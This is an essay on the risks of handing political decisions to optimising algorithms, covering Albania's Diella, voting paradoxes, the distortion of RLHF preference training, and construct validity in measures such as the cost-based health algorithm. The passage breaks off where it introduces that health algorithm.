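# The risks of letting optimising algorithms make political decisions

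## What it means to hand a political decision to an optimising algorithm

An optimising algorithm, or optimiser, is a procedure that searches among options for the one that scores best on some numerical measure. Companies use optimisers to route lorries and to pick which advert a person sees. Governments have begun to use them too, along with AI models that predict and sort, for work that politicians and officials used to do alone, such as choosing whom to inspect, which rules to repeal and which firm gets a contract. Some people would also let such systems make policy choices, meaning decisions that bind a whole community, such as setting a tax rate or a budget. The basic worry is that an optimiser needs a number to work on, and what a public wants is not a number, so somebody has to choose one to stand in for it. A policy can then score very well while most of the people living under it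 dislike it.

### A city divides its budget

Suppose a city council has €14 million left after fixed costs to spend on roads, buses and libraries. The council wants residents to be better off. Nobody can measure that directly, so the finance office uses a yearly survey in which residents rate the city's services. The survey score is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what people care about.

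Analysts then compare past surveys with past budgets. Suppose they conclude that spending r, b and l million on roads, buses and libraries adds this many points to the city's score:

3√r + 2√b + √l

The square roots mean that each extra million does less good than the one before. This formula is the objective, the quantity the optimiser has to maximise. An even three-way split scores about 13 points. The best split scores 14, with €9 million for roads, €4 million for buses and €1 million for libraries. With a formula of this shape, the best amounts are always proportional to the squares of the weights, which here are 3, 2 and 1.

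The weights are open to dispute even though the arithmetic isn't. If drivers answer the survey more often than bus passengers do, the weights of 3 and 2 may reflect little more than who responded. Swapping them would move €5 million from roads to buses without a vote by any councillor. And once officials base decisions on the survey score, it tends to become a worse guide to how residents are doing, a pattern economists call Goodhart's law.

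The city still has to decide which streets get the road money. Residents send in 5,000 repair requests, and the city sorts them with a classifier, a model that assigns each case to a category, here "urgent" or "can wait". The model can learn from 1,000 old requests that engineers have marked with the right category, and these marks are called labels. With a modern language model, staff can instead describe the two categories in words. Either way, the city has to test the model against answers it treats as correct, which are called the ground truth. Despite the name, the ground truth about which street deserves the money first is the opinion of the people who did the marking, because an engineer can't measure it the way they can measure the depth of a pothole.

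The classifier estimates the probability that each request is urgent, say 0.35, and an official can ignore that score. It becomes a decision-maker once someone attaches a threshold and an action to the score, so that every request above 0.2 gets a repair crew, every request below it is refused, and nobody reviews the requests. The threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If leaving an urgent hole open is four times as bad as sending a crew unnecessarily, the city does best to send a crew whenever the probability is above 1/(1 + 4), which is 0.2. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold drops to 0.1, so more streets get a crew and the money runs out sooner. How to weigh a cyclist's broken wrist against a crew's wasted afternoon is a political judgement, which this system records as a number in a settings file.

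### Stages of a decision and degrees of delegation

The word "decide" covers at least three jobs. Setting goals means saying what the money is for (satisfaction, fewer road deaths, help for the poorest district) and how much of one goal the city would give up for another. Choosing the means is dividing the money to serve those goals. Applying a rule to a case is working out whether Mill Street qualifies under existing rules. These jobs can overlap, as when a council sets the goal of "better transport" and lets software divide the money between roads and buses. The software is then choosing between drivers and bus passengers, which many voters would call a question about goals.

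How much the city hands over is a separate question. It hands over the least when it uses a model only for advice. For example, a model may estimate the effects of a new bus line, but the councillors are free to decide as they like. An AI delegate, an AI agent that speaks for an absent resident, is also advisory as long as its vote isn't counted.

An optimiser that ranks options for people to choose from makes more of the decision than it seems to. Councillors may choose freely among five budgets, but they never see the thousands that the optimiser discarded. A shortlist has the same effect. According to Pillay (2025), in *The World's First AI-Powered Minister Tests the Future of Government*, the US Department of Government Efficiency reportedly used AI to flag 100,000 federal regulations for possible elimination.

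The next arrangement is a default that humans may override. Although the human is formally in charge, a clerk with 300 files a day will mostly click "approve" if he has to answer for any override that goes wrong but probably not for a default that does. This tendency to rely on automated decisions is called automation bias. U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, sees some good in it, because relying on software that applies consistent and open rules leaves less room for an official's whim. U4 also warns that the same habit can hide corruption behind a calculation that nobody feels able to dispute.

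A binding decision takes effect without anyone's assent, and governments automated some of these long before AI. Since 1941 the United States has used a fixed formula to divide the seats in its House of Representatives among the states. After each census, officials apply the formula and the result stands. Few people find this sinister, because the formula is short, Congress chose it in the open, and anyone with a spreadsheet can check the answer. None of this is true of a large AI model, so the degree of delegation cannot be the only thing that matters. Cary Coglianese, a law professor whom Pillay interviewed, says the stakes matter too ("a $10 fine is different from 10 years in jail") and wants scrutiny and public involvement to increase with both the stakes and the degree of delegation.

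### From technocracy to the AI mayor

The hope of replacing political judgement with calculation is older than the computer. In the early 1930s the American technocracy movement, which gathered around the engineer Howard Scott, wanted to put engineers in charge of the economy and replace money with energy certificates. Its followers took it as settled that the economy should produce plenty and waste little, and they treated every remaining question as a technical problem.

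Chile came closer to building such a system between 1971 and 1973, when the British management theorist Stafford Beer designed Project Cybersyn for President Salvador Allende's government. State-run factories sent production figures by telex to a computer in Santiago, software flagged figures outside the expected range, and officials were to meet in an operations room to decide what to do. When about 40,000 truck drivers went on strike in 1972, the government used the network to locate supplies and work out how to move them, and it got through the strike. The telex machines helped most, because they let people communicate quickly. The project did very little optimising before the coup of September 1973 ended it.

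Running a machine as a candidate is a more recent idea. In 2018 Michihito Matsuda campaigned for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, with a humanoid robot as the face of the campaign and a plan for an AI to collect and evaluate residents' requests. Matsuda lost. Kayser-Bril reviewed similar attempts for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, and the candidates won few votes. Andrew Gray, who promised to let opinion-gathering software guide him as a member of parliament, got 99 votes out of about 36,000 in northern England in 2023. Victor Miller got 327 out of 11,500 in the 2024 race for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, where he proposed to govern with the help of a chatbot. OpenAI cut off Miller's access to the underlying model during the campaign, which suggests that the company would have had power over the mayor's office if he had won.

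In March 2023 Romania's government presented Ion, an advisory system that was supposed to analyse and summarise what Romanians wanted. The prime minister's live "dialogue" with it turned out to be staged, Kayser-Bril writes, and by early 2025 Ion's website no longer responded.

| Case | Stage | Degree of delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Project Cybersyn, Chile, 1971–73 | Choosing means | Advice |
| House seats formula, United States, since 1941 | Applying a rule to a case | Binding decision |
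| Matsuda's campaign, Tama, 2018 | Setting goals and choosing means | Unclear; Matsuda lost |
| Ion, Romania, 2023 | Setting goals | Advice |
| Flagging of federal regulations, United States, 2025 | Choosing means | A shortlist for humans |

None of the AI systems in the table had the power to bind anyone. In September 2025 Albania announced one that would.

### Albania's virtual minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the state's portal for public services. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) made it with Microsoft by further training one of OpenAI's GPT models. Pillay reported that by October it had issued more than 36,000 official documents to citizens.

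On 11 September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a piece of software, as a member of his new cabinet. Diella would "manage and award" all public tenders, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune (2025), and Rama promised that tenders would be "100% free of corruption". He also saw an advantage in the fact that Diella "has no cousins", "because cousins are a big issue in Albania". Tenders have long been a source of scandal in the country, which hopes to join the European Union by 2030.

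Taken literally, this was a binding decision about public money, but the legal documents provided for much less. President Bajram Begaj's decree of 12 September appointed Rama and made him responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. The list of ministers that Begaj approved three days later did not include Diella, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). On 18 September Rama showed parliament a video of the avatar in traditional dress, whose script described it as "not here to replace people, but to help them" (Fortune, 2025). Opposition members banged on their desks until the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

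By October the plan had shrunk. Enio Kaso, AKSHI's director of AI, and others described to Pillay a system that would draft a contract's terms of reference, specify who may bid, set a price ceiling and check the bidders' documents. A human procurement expert would sign off each step, and none of it was yet in use. This is much less than awarding tenders, but it still matters because whoever writes the eligibility criteria can often determine who wins before any bids arrive.

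It also matters who controls the software. Kayser-Bril had argued in the first weeks that if nobody can audit an AI, corrupt officials could tamper with its code or training data to favour certain bidders and leave no trace. Kayser-Bril was speculating and had no evidence that anyone intended to do this. Tirana Times reported that on 16 December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors announced the findings of an investigation into rigged tenders at AKSHI itself, and that two senior officials were placed under house arrest.

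IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) describes the case as of August 2026, drawing on work by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. Prosecutors had charged the agency's director and deputy director with violating procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation, but had not indicted anyone. The authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. Prosecutors also suspected that criminals had kidnapped a technology entrepreneur to force the withdrawal of appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, so the case is not evidence that anyone has corrupted the software. It does weaken Rama's argument about cousins, because the people who build and run the system can have cousins.

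Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees that mention the virtual minister. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026, in a decision reprinted in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026). The government won, but the judges held that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. They rejected the challenge because none of the three grounds of review they considered applied. They found that the wording affected only the prime minister and laid down no general rule, that the members of parliament were not a party to any dispute between branches of government, and that there was no actual official whose eligibility the court could examine.

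The court gave its full reasons later, on 9 November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reported that the court found Diella to be a computer program without legal capacity, not a minister or a ministry. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

Eight days later, on 17 November 2026, the government presented a new model of centralised procurement. According to the Media and Information Agency's official account, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, technology will support every step of the process while humans continue to make the decisions. Rama described a virtual file for each business, which would draw on more than 40 public registers so that firms no longer have to collect paperwork to bid. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reported that a second assistant, "Gjoni", will join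 Diella. But Rama said that the government was now ready to *start* building the new electronic system, and that Diella "is being prepared" for its part in it.

Rama's speech also relied on proxies. He said that only 23% of Albanian public contracts drew a single bid, against 32.3% in the European Union in 2025, and offered this as a sign of health. It may well be one, but a tender with bids from three colluding firms would also count as competitive by this measure. The goal of lowering the single-bid rate would not lead an optimiser to reject such a tender.

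On the evidence up to early December 2026, Albania has not delegated the power to award contracts. Diella answers questions and issues documents on e-Albania, which is applying rules to simple cases. McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025) reports that the government also planned to give each of the 83 governing-party members of parliament an AI assistant by the end of 2026. These assistants would have an advisory role, transcribing sessions and suggesting replies in debate. Some accounts credit Diella with more. Koha's *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption* cites a December 2025 analysis by experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations, who found that the AI ministry had already made tender decisions more efficient and impartial. That finding is hard to reconcile with Pillay's report that nobody had deployed the system two months earlier, or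 with Rama's remark, almost a year later, that the building work was about to begin.

Diella's role in evaluating bids is unsettled. Evaluation was not among the four tasks of October 2025, but in November 2026 Rama listed it among the things that will be "under Diella's supervision", with humans still deciding. If evaluators receive a score with each bid and rarely depart from it, the score will be a default that humans may override, and the court's ruling on formal powers will not show how often they do. Economy minister Delina Ibrahimaj aims to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of next year, most likely 2027, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*.

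## What "the will of the people" can mean

"The will of the people" can mean quite different things, and an algorithm would have to do something different for each meaning. Romania's government promised that Ion would find out what Romanians wanted, and Matsuda hoped that an AI could do the same for the residents of Tama. Both plans rest on the assumption that a population wants things in roughly the way a person does, and that enough data would show what those things are.

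### Three conceptions

In the simplest conception, the will of the people is the sum of the preferences citizens already have. A system built on this idea should measure those preferences as accurately as it can and combine them, whether the measurements come from ballots, surveys or a model's predictions. If a model could predict everyone's preferences perfectly, the government would be spending money on elections to collect data it already had.

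Another conception is that the will of the people is the result of a fair procedure. The people decide by following a rule that treats them as equals, such as one person, one vote, and the result can't be checked against some separate fact about what they "really" wanted. On this view, an algorithm may count the votes if it follows the agreed rule and outsiders can check that it did. It may not replace the votes with a forecast, however good, because a forecast only predicts what the people would decide.

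In the remaining conception, the popular will is a view that citizens form by arguing in public about what would be good for all of them. Part of this idea goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who in 1762 distinguished the will of all, the sum of what people want for themselves, from the general will, which is for the common interest. If ten shepherds share a pasture and each wants to graze more sheep, the will of all is for more sheep, but the general will is for a limit that keeps the grass alive.

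As Revel and Pénigaud (2025) point out in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Rousseau's general will was both the outcome of a majority vote under certain conditions and the decision each person would reach after due reflection. He also wanted citizens to make up their own minds, without being swayed by factions or clever speakers. The political scientist William Riker later summed up Rousseau's method for finding the general will: "compute it by consulting the citizens". Software could find the general will this way only if citizens reported what they think is good for everyone. Most of the data that companies hold about people, such as what they buy and click on, concerns what they want for themselves.

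For the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, the will of the people forms through public argument. Revel and Pénigaud describe his two tracks. In cafés, unions, protests and newspapers, people discover problems and try out reasons without having to decide anything. Parliaments, courts and agencies then turn public opinion into binding law and have to justify it to citizens, who can reopen the matter later. On this view, even a perfect measurement of today's preferences comes too early, because people have not yet argued them through. Software might help by summarising arguments or showing people objections they hadn't met, but a system that collects preferences one day and acts on them the next leaves out the public argument.

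Suppose 60% of a town's residents oppose a new homeless shelter, and a model predicts this correctly. If the popular will is the sum of individual preferences, the town can cancel the shelter without a vote. If it is the outcome of a fair procedure, the town has to hold the vote even though everyone can guess the result. If it comes from public argument, the town should hold hearings first, because some of the 60% may change their minds after hearing from the people who would sleep there.

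The sum needs only data, so it looks like the easiest of these for an optimiser, but even complete and accurate data may not produce a single answer.

### Majority cycles

Imagine that three members of the city council have to choose one service to receive a spare €1 million. They rank the options like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Roads | Buses | Libraries |
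| Ben | Buses | Libraries | Roads |
| Clara | Libraries | Roads | Buses |

Ana and Clara prefer roads to buses, so roads beat buses 2 to 1. Ana and Ben prefer buses to libraries, so buses beat libraries. But Ben and Clara prefer libraries to roads, so roads lose to libraries even though they beat buses, which beat libraries. Whichever option the council picks, two of its three members would prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. An option that beats every other option head to head is now called a Condorcet winner, and this council doesn't have one.

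A cycle gives power to whoever sets the order of voting. If Clara is the chair, she can put roads against buses first and then put the winner, roads, against libraries. Libraries win, and people may not notice that buses would have beaten them. If Ana foresees this, she can vote for buses in the first round, although she prefers roads. Buses then reach the final and beat libraries, so Ana gets her second choice instead of her last.

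Elections rarely lack a Condorcet winner, a candidate who would beat each of the others head to head. *BallotRank* (2026) reports one in all but two of 538 American elections in which voters ranked the candidates, and *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) found that only 13 of 1,171 elections had none. One exception was the 2022 election for a school director in Oakland, California. According to *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023), Hutchinson would have beaten Resnick, Resnick would have beaten Manigo, and Manigo would have beaten Hutchinson.

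These figures are reassuring about elections, but an optimiser may have to choose among many more options than a handful of candidates. *BallotRank* found a Condorcet winner in only 73.62% of the 22,309 polls that people set up on a free voting website. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if people ranked options at random, the chance of a cycle somewhere among the options would approach certainty as the number of options grew. Real people don't rank at random, though, and cycles can't occur if, for example, everyone judges the options by how close each one is to their own place on a left-right scale.

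Majority voting works badly for dividing money, though. Suppose three districts share the city's €14 million and each wants as much as it can get. Whatever the split, somebody can propose taking money from one district and dividing it equally between the other two, and those two will outvote the third. An optimiser instructed to keep moving to any budget that a majority prefers would never stop.

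### Ostrogorski's paradox

Questions with two possible answers avoid cycles, but several of them together cause a different problem. *Complexities of Majority Voting* explains that a unique majority is guaranteed only when there is a single issue with exactly two options. Suppose that parties X and Y take opposite sides on taxes, housing and transport, and that each of five voters backs the party they agree with on more issues.

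| Voter | Taxes | Housing | Transport | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | X | X |
| 2 | X | X | X | X |
| 3 | X | Y | Y | Y |
| 4 | Y | X | Y | Y |
| 5 | Y | Y | X | Y |
| Result | X, 3–2 | X, 3–2 | X, 3–2 | Y, 3–2 |

One side can have the more popular position on every issue and still lose the election. According to Drutman's *The Paradoxical Reason Republicans Win Elections Despite Unpopular Policies*, Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt published this puzzle in 1976. They named it after Moisei Ostrogorski, an early critic of mass parties who had warned about mixing many issues in one election.

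Suppose one company builds a system to predict every voter's position on every issue and enact the majority's view on each, while a rival builds one to predict every voter's choice of party and enact the winner's programme. Both systems predict perfectly, yet one enacts everything X wanted and the other everything Y wanted. More data can't settle which outcome is the will of the people, because there is no factual disagreement between their predictions.

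Deciding issue by issue would leave voters 3, 4 and 5, who are a majority, on the losing side of two issues out of three, so it is not necessarily the more democratic method. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out in the same year, 1976, that a majority can lose on most issues in this way.

The full paradox is probably rare. *On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox* puts its probability below 2% for three issues and a large electorate, and near zero for four. These figures cover only the strict version, in which the losing party holds the majority position on every issue. Smaller mismatches are easier to find. Before the 2024 presidential election, Drutman looked at American survey answers on abortion, healthcare, immigration and the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. The Democrats' position was more popular on all four topics, and 27.2% of voters agreed with them on everything,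 compared with 15.1% for the Republicans. The race was still close. Drutman thinks this was partly because the issues were bundled and because many voters gave extra weight to those on which they sided with Republicans. The survey answers can't rule out that some of these voters simply trusted one party more.

### Arrow, Riker and Mackie

The choice of voting rule can matter even when there is no cycle and only one issue. *Democracy Defended*, by the political theorist Gerry Mackie, gives an example with 100 voters, applied here to the city's services. Forty people rank roads first, then buses, then libraries. Thirty-five rank libraries first, then buses, then roads. Twenty-five rank buses first, then libraries, then roads. If the service with the most first choices wins, the money goes to roads, which 60 people put last. If the top two go to a run-off, libraries beat roads by 60 to 40. If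 the city compares every pair, buses win, because they beat roads 60 to 40 and libraries 65 to 35. Each rule has defenders, and they produce different winners even when everyone votes honestly and the votes are counted correctly.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no cleverer rule escapes this kind of trouble. Arrow considered rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking for the group, and asked for four things:

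- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone ranks x above y, the group ranks x above y.
- How the group ranks x against y depends only on how individuals rank x against y, and not on what they think of some third option.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always become the group's preferences.

No rule satisfies all four conditions. Comparing options pair by pair satisfies the last three, but it can produce a cycle instead of a consistent ranking. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) describes Arrow's theorem as a formal generalisation of that cycle. The theorem applies to software as well as ballot boxes, so a more powerful computer can't avoid the problem.

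*Can Populism Be Defended?* (Dowding 2006) uses an example adapted from Mackie to show why the third condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, matters. Nine people are going to a reception where the caterer will serve only one drink. Five are from the business school and rank beer first and coffee second. Four are teetotal theologians who rank coffee first and beer last. They use the Borda count, which gives no points to a person's last choice, one point to the next one up, and so on. With six drinks on the list, coffee beats beer by 40 points to 25.

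The organiser, who wants alcohol, then adds wine, gin, whisky and vodka to the list. The business school ranks these between beer and coffee, and the theologians rank them below beer. Beer now beats coffee by 61 to 56, although nobody has changed their mind about either drink. The theologians can retaliate by pretending to like beer even less than vodka, after which coffee wins by 56 to 45. Whoever writes the list of options can influence the result as the organiser did. If an AI system generates the options, the people who configured it have this power, whether or not they know it.

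Riker used all this to argue against populism in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982). The Cato Institute's *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless* describes populism in Riker's sense as the claims that government policy ought to be the will of the people and that the people are free when their wishes are law. Riker argued that the popular will is not well defined, because different reasonable rules turn the same preferences into different results and nothing independent of the rules shows which result is right. He thought a society could not solve this by adopting one rule and calling its result the popular will, because people can manipulate every rule by controlling the agenda or voting insincerely, so no one can be sure that a given result reflects what voters sincerely wanted. In his view, the only purpose left for elections is to let voters throw out bad rulers.

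This undermines the claim that an algorithm should govern because it has calculated what the people want. It can also serve as an excuse for getting rid of elections. Mackie recalls asking someone who knew China well about the student movement for democracy there, and being told that Arrow and Riker had shown democracy to be meaningless, so China needed a paternalistic dictatorship. That doesn't follow, because if voters' preferences don't add up to a popular will, a dictator or an AI has not found one either.

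The main reply to Riker, according to Ingham (2013), disputes the facts, and Mackie has developed it in the most detail. Mackie examined the dozen or so cases, from nearly 3,000 years of politics, in which politicians had supposedly exploited a cycle or rigged an agenda, and argued that in each case the manipulation either did not happen or is supported by very weak evidence. Dowding considers this the best part of Mackie's book. Mackie also rejected the independence condition and defended the Borda count, because it lowers the score of the majority's favourite when 49% of voters rank that option last.

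Dowding is less persuaded by this second argument, because the reception shows that the Borda count can reward whoever adds extra options to the list. Mackie also objected that if results are as arbitrary as Riker believed, politicians have no reason to behave well, since they may lose their seats anyway. Dowding answers that "arbitrary" doesn't mean random in Riker's argument, and that elections still give politicians a reason to behave well as long as bad ones are more likely to lose.

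Mackie seems to be right about ordinary elections, where a few candidates compete and a Condorcet winner nearly always exists. This supports using a system to choose among four well-known candidates much more than using one to search thousands of budgets, where majority preferences are more likely to cycle and the software itself generates the options.

### What votes hide about intensity

Rankings also leave out how much people care. Suppose a city must choose between A and B. Fifty-one per cent of residents are nearly indifferent, valuing A at 0.51 and B at 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other 49% value A at 0 and B at 1. A wins the vote, but it produces an average welfare of 0.51 × 0.51, or about 0.26, whereas B would have produced 0.51 × 0.49 + 0.49 × 1, or about 0.74.

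Researchers call the ratio between these two figures distortion. It measures how many times more total welfare the best option would give than the option a voting rule picks, and here it is about 2.8. The distortion of a voting rule is the highest ratio that any population could produce. With two options and values that sum to 1 for each person, as they do here, the distortion of majority rule is at most 3. With more options, the possible loss grows quickly.

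This suggests a way around Arrow, who allowed only rankings as inputs. If everyone's welfare came as a number on a common scale, the city could add the numbers up and never get a cycle. But someone has to decide what counts as a common scale. The choice hardly matters in this example, because the majority's stakes would have to be about 48 times as large before A came out ahead. In closer cases the scale determines the winner, and there is no agreed way to check whether one person's 0.6 is the same as another's. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) makes the wider point that there is no established science of what goal function to optimise for.

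It is also not obvious that a fair decision should maximise total welfare. Dowding imagines that the five people from the business school are alcoholics, whose craving for beer is stronger than the theologians' displeasure at having nothing to drink. Adding up the strength of everyone's preferences would favour beer, yet most people would probably still side with the theologians. Dowding thinks liberals would protect the theologians with a special right, and that a better way of counting preferences is not the answer.

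### Distortion in AI preference training

AI companies face the same difficulty when they train a chatbot to give answers people like. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two answers, over many pairs. The company uses these choices to train a model that scores answers, then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well. The scoring model treats all the choices as if they came from one person. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this person a "mythical user" and ask how badly real users could fare on average when a company optimises for the mythical one.

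In their model, each user gives every option a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between two options partly at random. The probability of choosing x over y rises along an S-shaped curve as the user values x more relative to y. The higher the number β, the more reliably choices follow values. When β is about 4.6, a user picks an option valued at 1 over an option valued at 0 99% of the time.

Because people are inconsistent, the percentages carry some information about how strongly they feel. Someone who barely cares picks almost at random, while someone who cares a great deal nearly always picks the same option. With β at 4.6, the lukewarm majority in the example above would choose A only 52% of the time and the minority would almost never choose it, so B would win about 73% of the comparisons.

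This information runs out at the top of the curve, because a person who already picks one option 99% of the time can't show that she cares twice as much. Gölz and colleagues use this to prove that some loss is unavoidable. Suppose that 2.3% of users value one particular option at 1 and everything else at 0, while all the others value that option at 0 and everything else at 0.01. Every comparison then comes out almost exactly 50–50. The data look like coin flips, so with many options and one comparison per user, no method can pick out the minority's option, even though it would give about 2.34 times as much average welfare as any of the rest. In general, no method can guarantee a distortion below

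(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is close to β/2 when β is large.

One existing method, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches this minimum. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons. When training can change the chatbot without limit, RLHF's worst case is at least about β for large β, which is twice the minimum. In practice, companies keep the chatbot close to its original behaviour, and then the worst case can grow exponentially with β.

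The reason is that the scores are a compromise. If most comparisons involve one popular answer, c, then the scores for a and b mainly reflect how each does against c, and they can come out in the wrong order. That does no harm if the chatbot can give answer c. But if the company's limit on how far the chatbot may change rules out c, the chatbot has to choose between a and b and may pick one that is far worse for users on average. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut that skips the separate scoring model, has the same problem. These are worst cases from a mathematical model, so they don't measure how much welfare users lose with any real chatbot. They show, however, that collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not necessarily fix the problem.

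A follow-up paper, *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026), extends the best possible guarantee to every group in a list drawn up in advance, even when the groups overlap. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. The improvement comes from giving different people different answers. A chatbot or a café can do that, but a policy choice binds everybody, so a city can't set one tax rate for people who like high taxes and another for people who don't. Nash learning would also be a strange way to govern, because it produces a lottery over the options, and few voters would want their council to choose the budget at random.

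### Proportional representation and common ground

Some researchers would guarantee each sizeable group some representation instead of relying on an average. Sara Fish and colleagues proposed a method called generative social choice, which picks a short list of statements to represent a population. Suppose five statements must represent 100 people, so that each stands for 20. Participants first give their opinions in their own words. A language model then writes a statement meant to satisfy 20 of them, and a model predicts how much each participant would like it. The 20 predicted to like it most count as represented, and the process repeats with everyone else. According to Revel and Pénigaud, if the models work as intended, no group of 20 would all prefer the same alternative statement to everything on the list. They add that participants liked statements a language model wrote without this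 procedure about as much, but those statements carry no such guarantee.

Five statements can describe the views in a divided town well, but the town has to choose one tax rate. For a single decision like this, the aim is to find common ground. Some online platforms look for it with "bridging" rules, which favour whatever has support on both sides of a divide. Revel and Pénigaud give an example in which 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of one statement, while 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans approve of another. A bridging rule ranks the second higher, even though about two-thirds of each party don't approve of it.

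*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more careful definition, based on an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin. Every group gets veto power in proportion to its size. For example, 30% of people can block a proposal if they all prefer the same set of options to it and that set contains more than 70% of the options. The options that no group can block form the "proportional veto core", which always contains at least one option.

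Suppose a language model writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a minority the other 1%. If a slight majority enjoys the insult, it can win under the voting rule used by the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind. The veto core lets a minority of 5% block the insult, because they prefer the other 99% of the options. In tests on preferences simulated by ChatGPT, common voting rules sometimes chose statements far from the veto core.

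The definition has limits that matter for policy. A group's veto depends on which options are available and how common they are, so the people who choose the language model also decide how much protection each group gets. Chooi and colleagues accept that this choice has to be broadly acceptable to the voters. The veto core also doesn't account for how strongly voters hold their preferences. In the example where A beats B by 51% to 49%, A is the only option in the core, however strongly the minority prefers B. The minority could block A only if it preferred more than 51% of the options to A, and B makes up only half of them, while the majority can block B.

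### How and when people are asked

All these methods assume that people already have preferences. Revel and Pénigaud doubt this. People often form a view only when asked, and that view depends on the options offered, the wording of the question and who will see the answer. A tenant voting in secret can go against her landlord's wishes without fear, while a public vote requires her to defend her choice to her neighbours, which may make her think harder about them. If secret and public votes produce different majorities, it is not clear that either is the real one.

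What people want also depends on when they are asked. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced information and a chance to discuss the issue, and then survey them again. Some change their minds, so a system that learned from the first survey might recommend a different policy from one that learned from the second. The second answers are better informed, but most of the population took no part in the discussion and may still hold the views recorded in the first survey.

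Revel and Pénigaud conclude that the collective will is indeterminate, but they think some accounts of it are better than others. A reasonable account changes when people's views really change, and citizens can recognise themselves in it or object that it misrepresents them. They would therefore use AI summaries to help a society understand its disagreements, but not to make binding decisions.

Voting is an imperfect measure too, so it is fair to ask why ballots should bind people when an AI summary should not. They answer partly that everyone can see how a ballot counts, while hardly anyone can trace how a language model weighed thousands of written opinions. They also worry about dissent. The loser of an election can say that the majority was wrong and try again, but a government that treats a model's output as what the people truly want can dismiss its opponents as people who don't know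 their own will.

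## Why optimising a measure can defeat its purpose

If a whole city agreed on one goal, healthier residents, it would avoid the problems of cycles and rival voting rules, but someone would still have to turn "healthier" into numbers. Those numbers may measure something other than health from the start, or they may measure it quite well until officials begin using them to choose policies.

### What makes a number a valid measure

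Nobody can measure poverty, safety or good teaching directly, the way they can measure height. Social scientists call these constructs and infer them from things they can observe. A measure has construct validity if it captures the construct it is meant to capture. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that much of the unfairness people find in software comes from a mismatch between a construct and its measure.

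A measure can misrepresent even something as simple as a monthly wage. Jacobs and Wallach cite a Human Rights Watch report on Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit whose software added up a claimant's pay over a rolling one-month period. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and the government would cut the benefit. Both payments were recorded correctly, but the calculation wrongly treated all the pay received in a month as the monthly wage.

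Political goals are harder to measure, because people also disagree about what the words mean. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Arrests depend partly on where the police patrol, so a program could predict arrests very accurately and still predict crime poorly. Many American school districts rate teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. A statistician can make these ratings more precise without finding out whether good teaching means raising test scores. Jacobs and Wallach regard disagreements over such definitions as disputes about values. They want people to argue about them openly, because those affected can hardly take part once the dispute is about equations.

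Researchers have standard checks for whether a measure agrees with other measures of the same construct (convergent validity) and whether it tracks something it shouldn't, such as a person's race (discriminant validity). *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) develops a test of discriminant validity for predictive software. A measure can agree very closely with others of the same construct and still fail badly on race, as happened in American hospitals.

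### The health-care algorithm that predicted cost

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so software helps choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product, using records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients at a large academic hospital. The health system automatically put forward everyone in the top 3% of risk scores for the programme, and it asked doctors to consider everyone above the 55th percentile.

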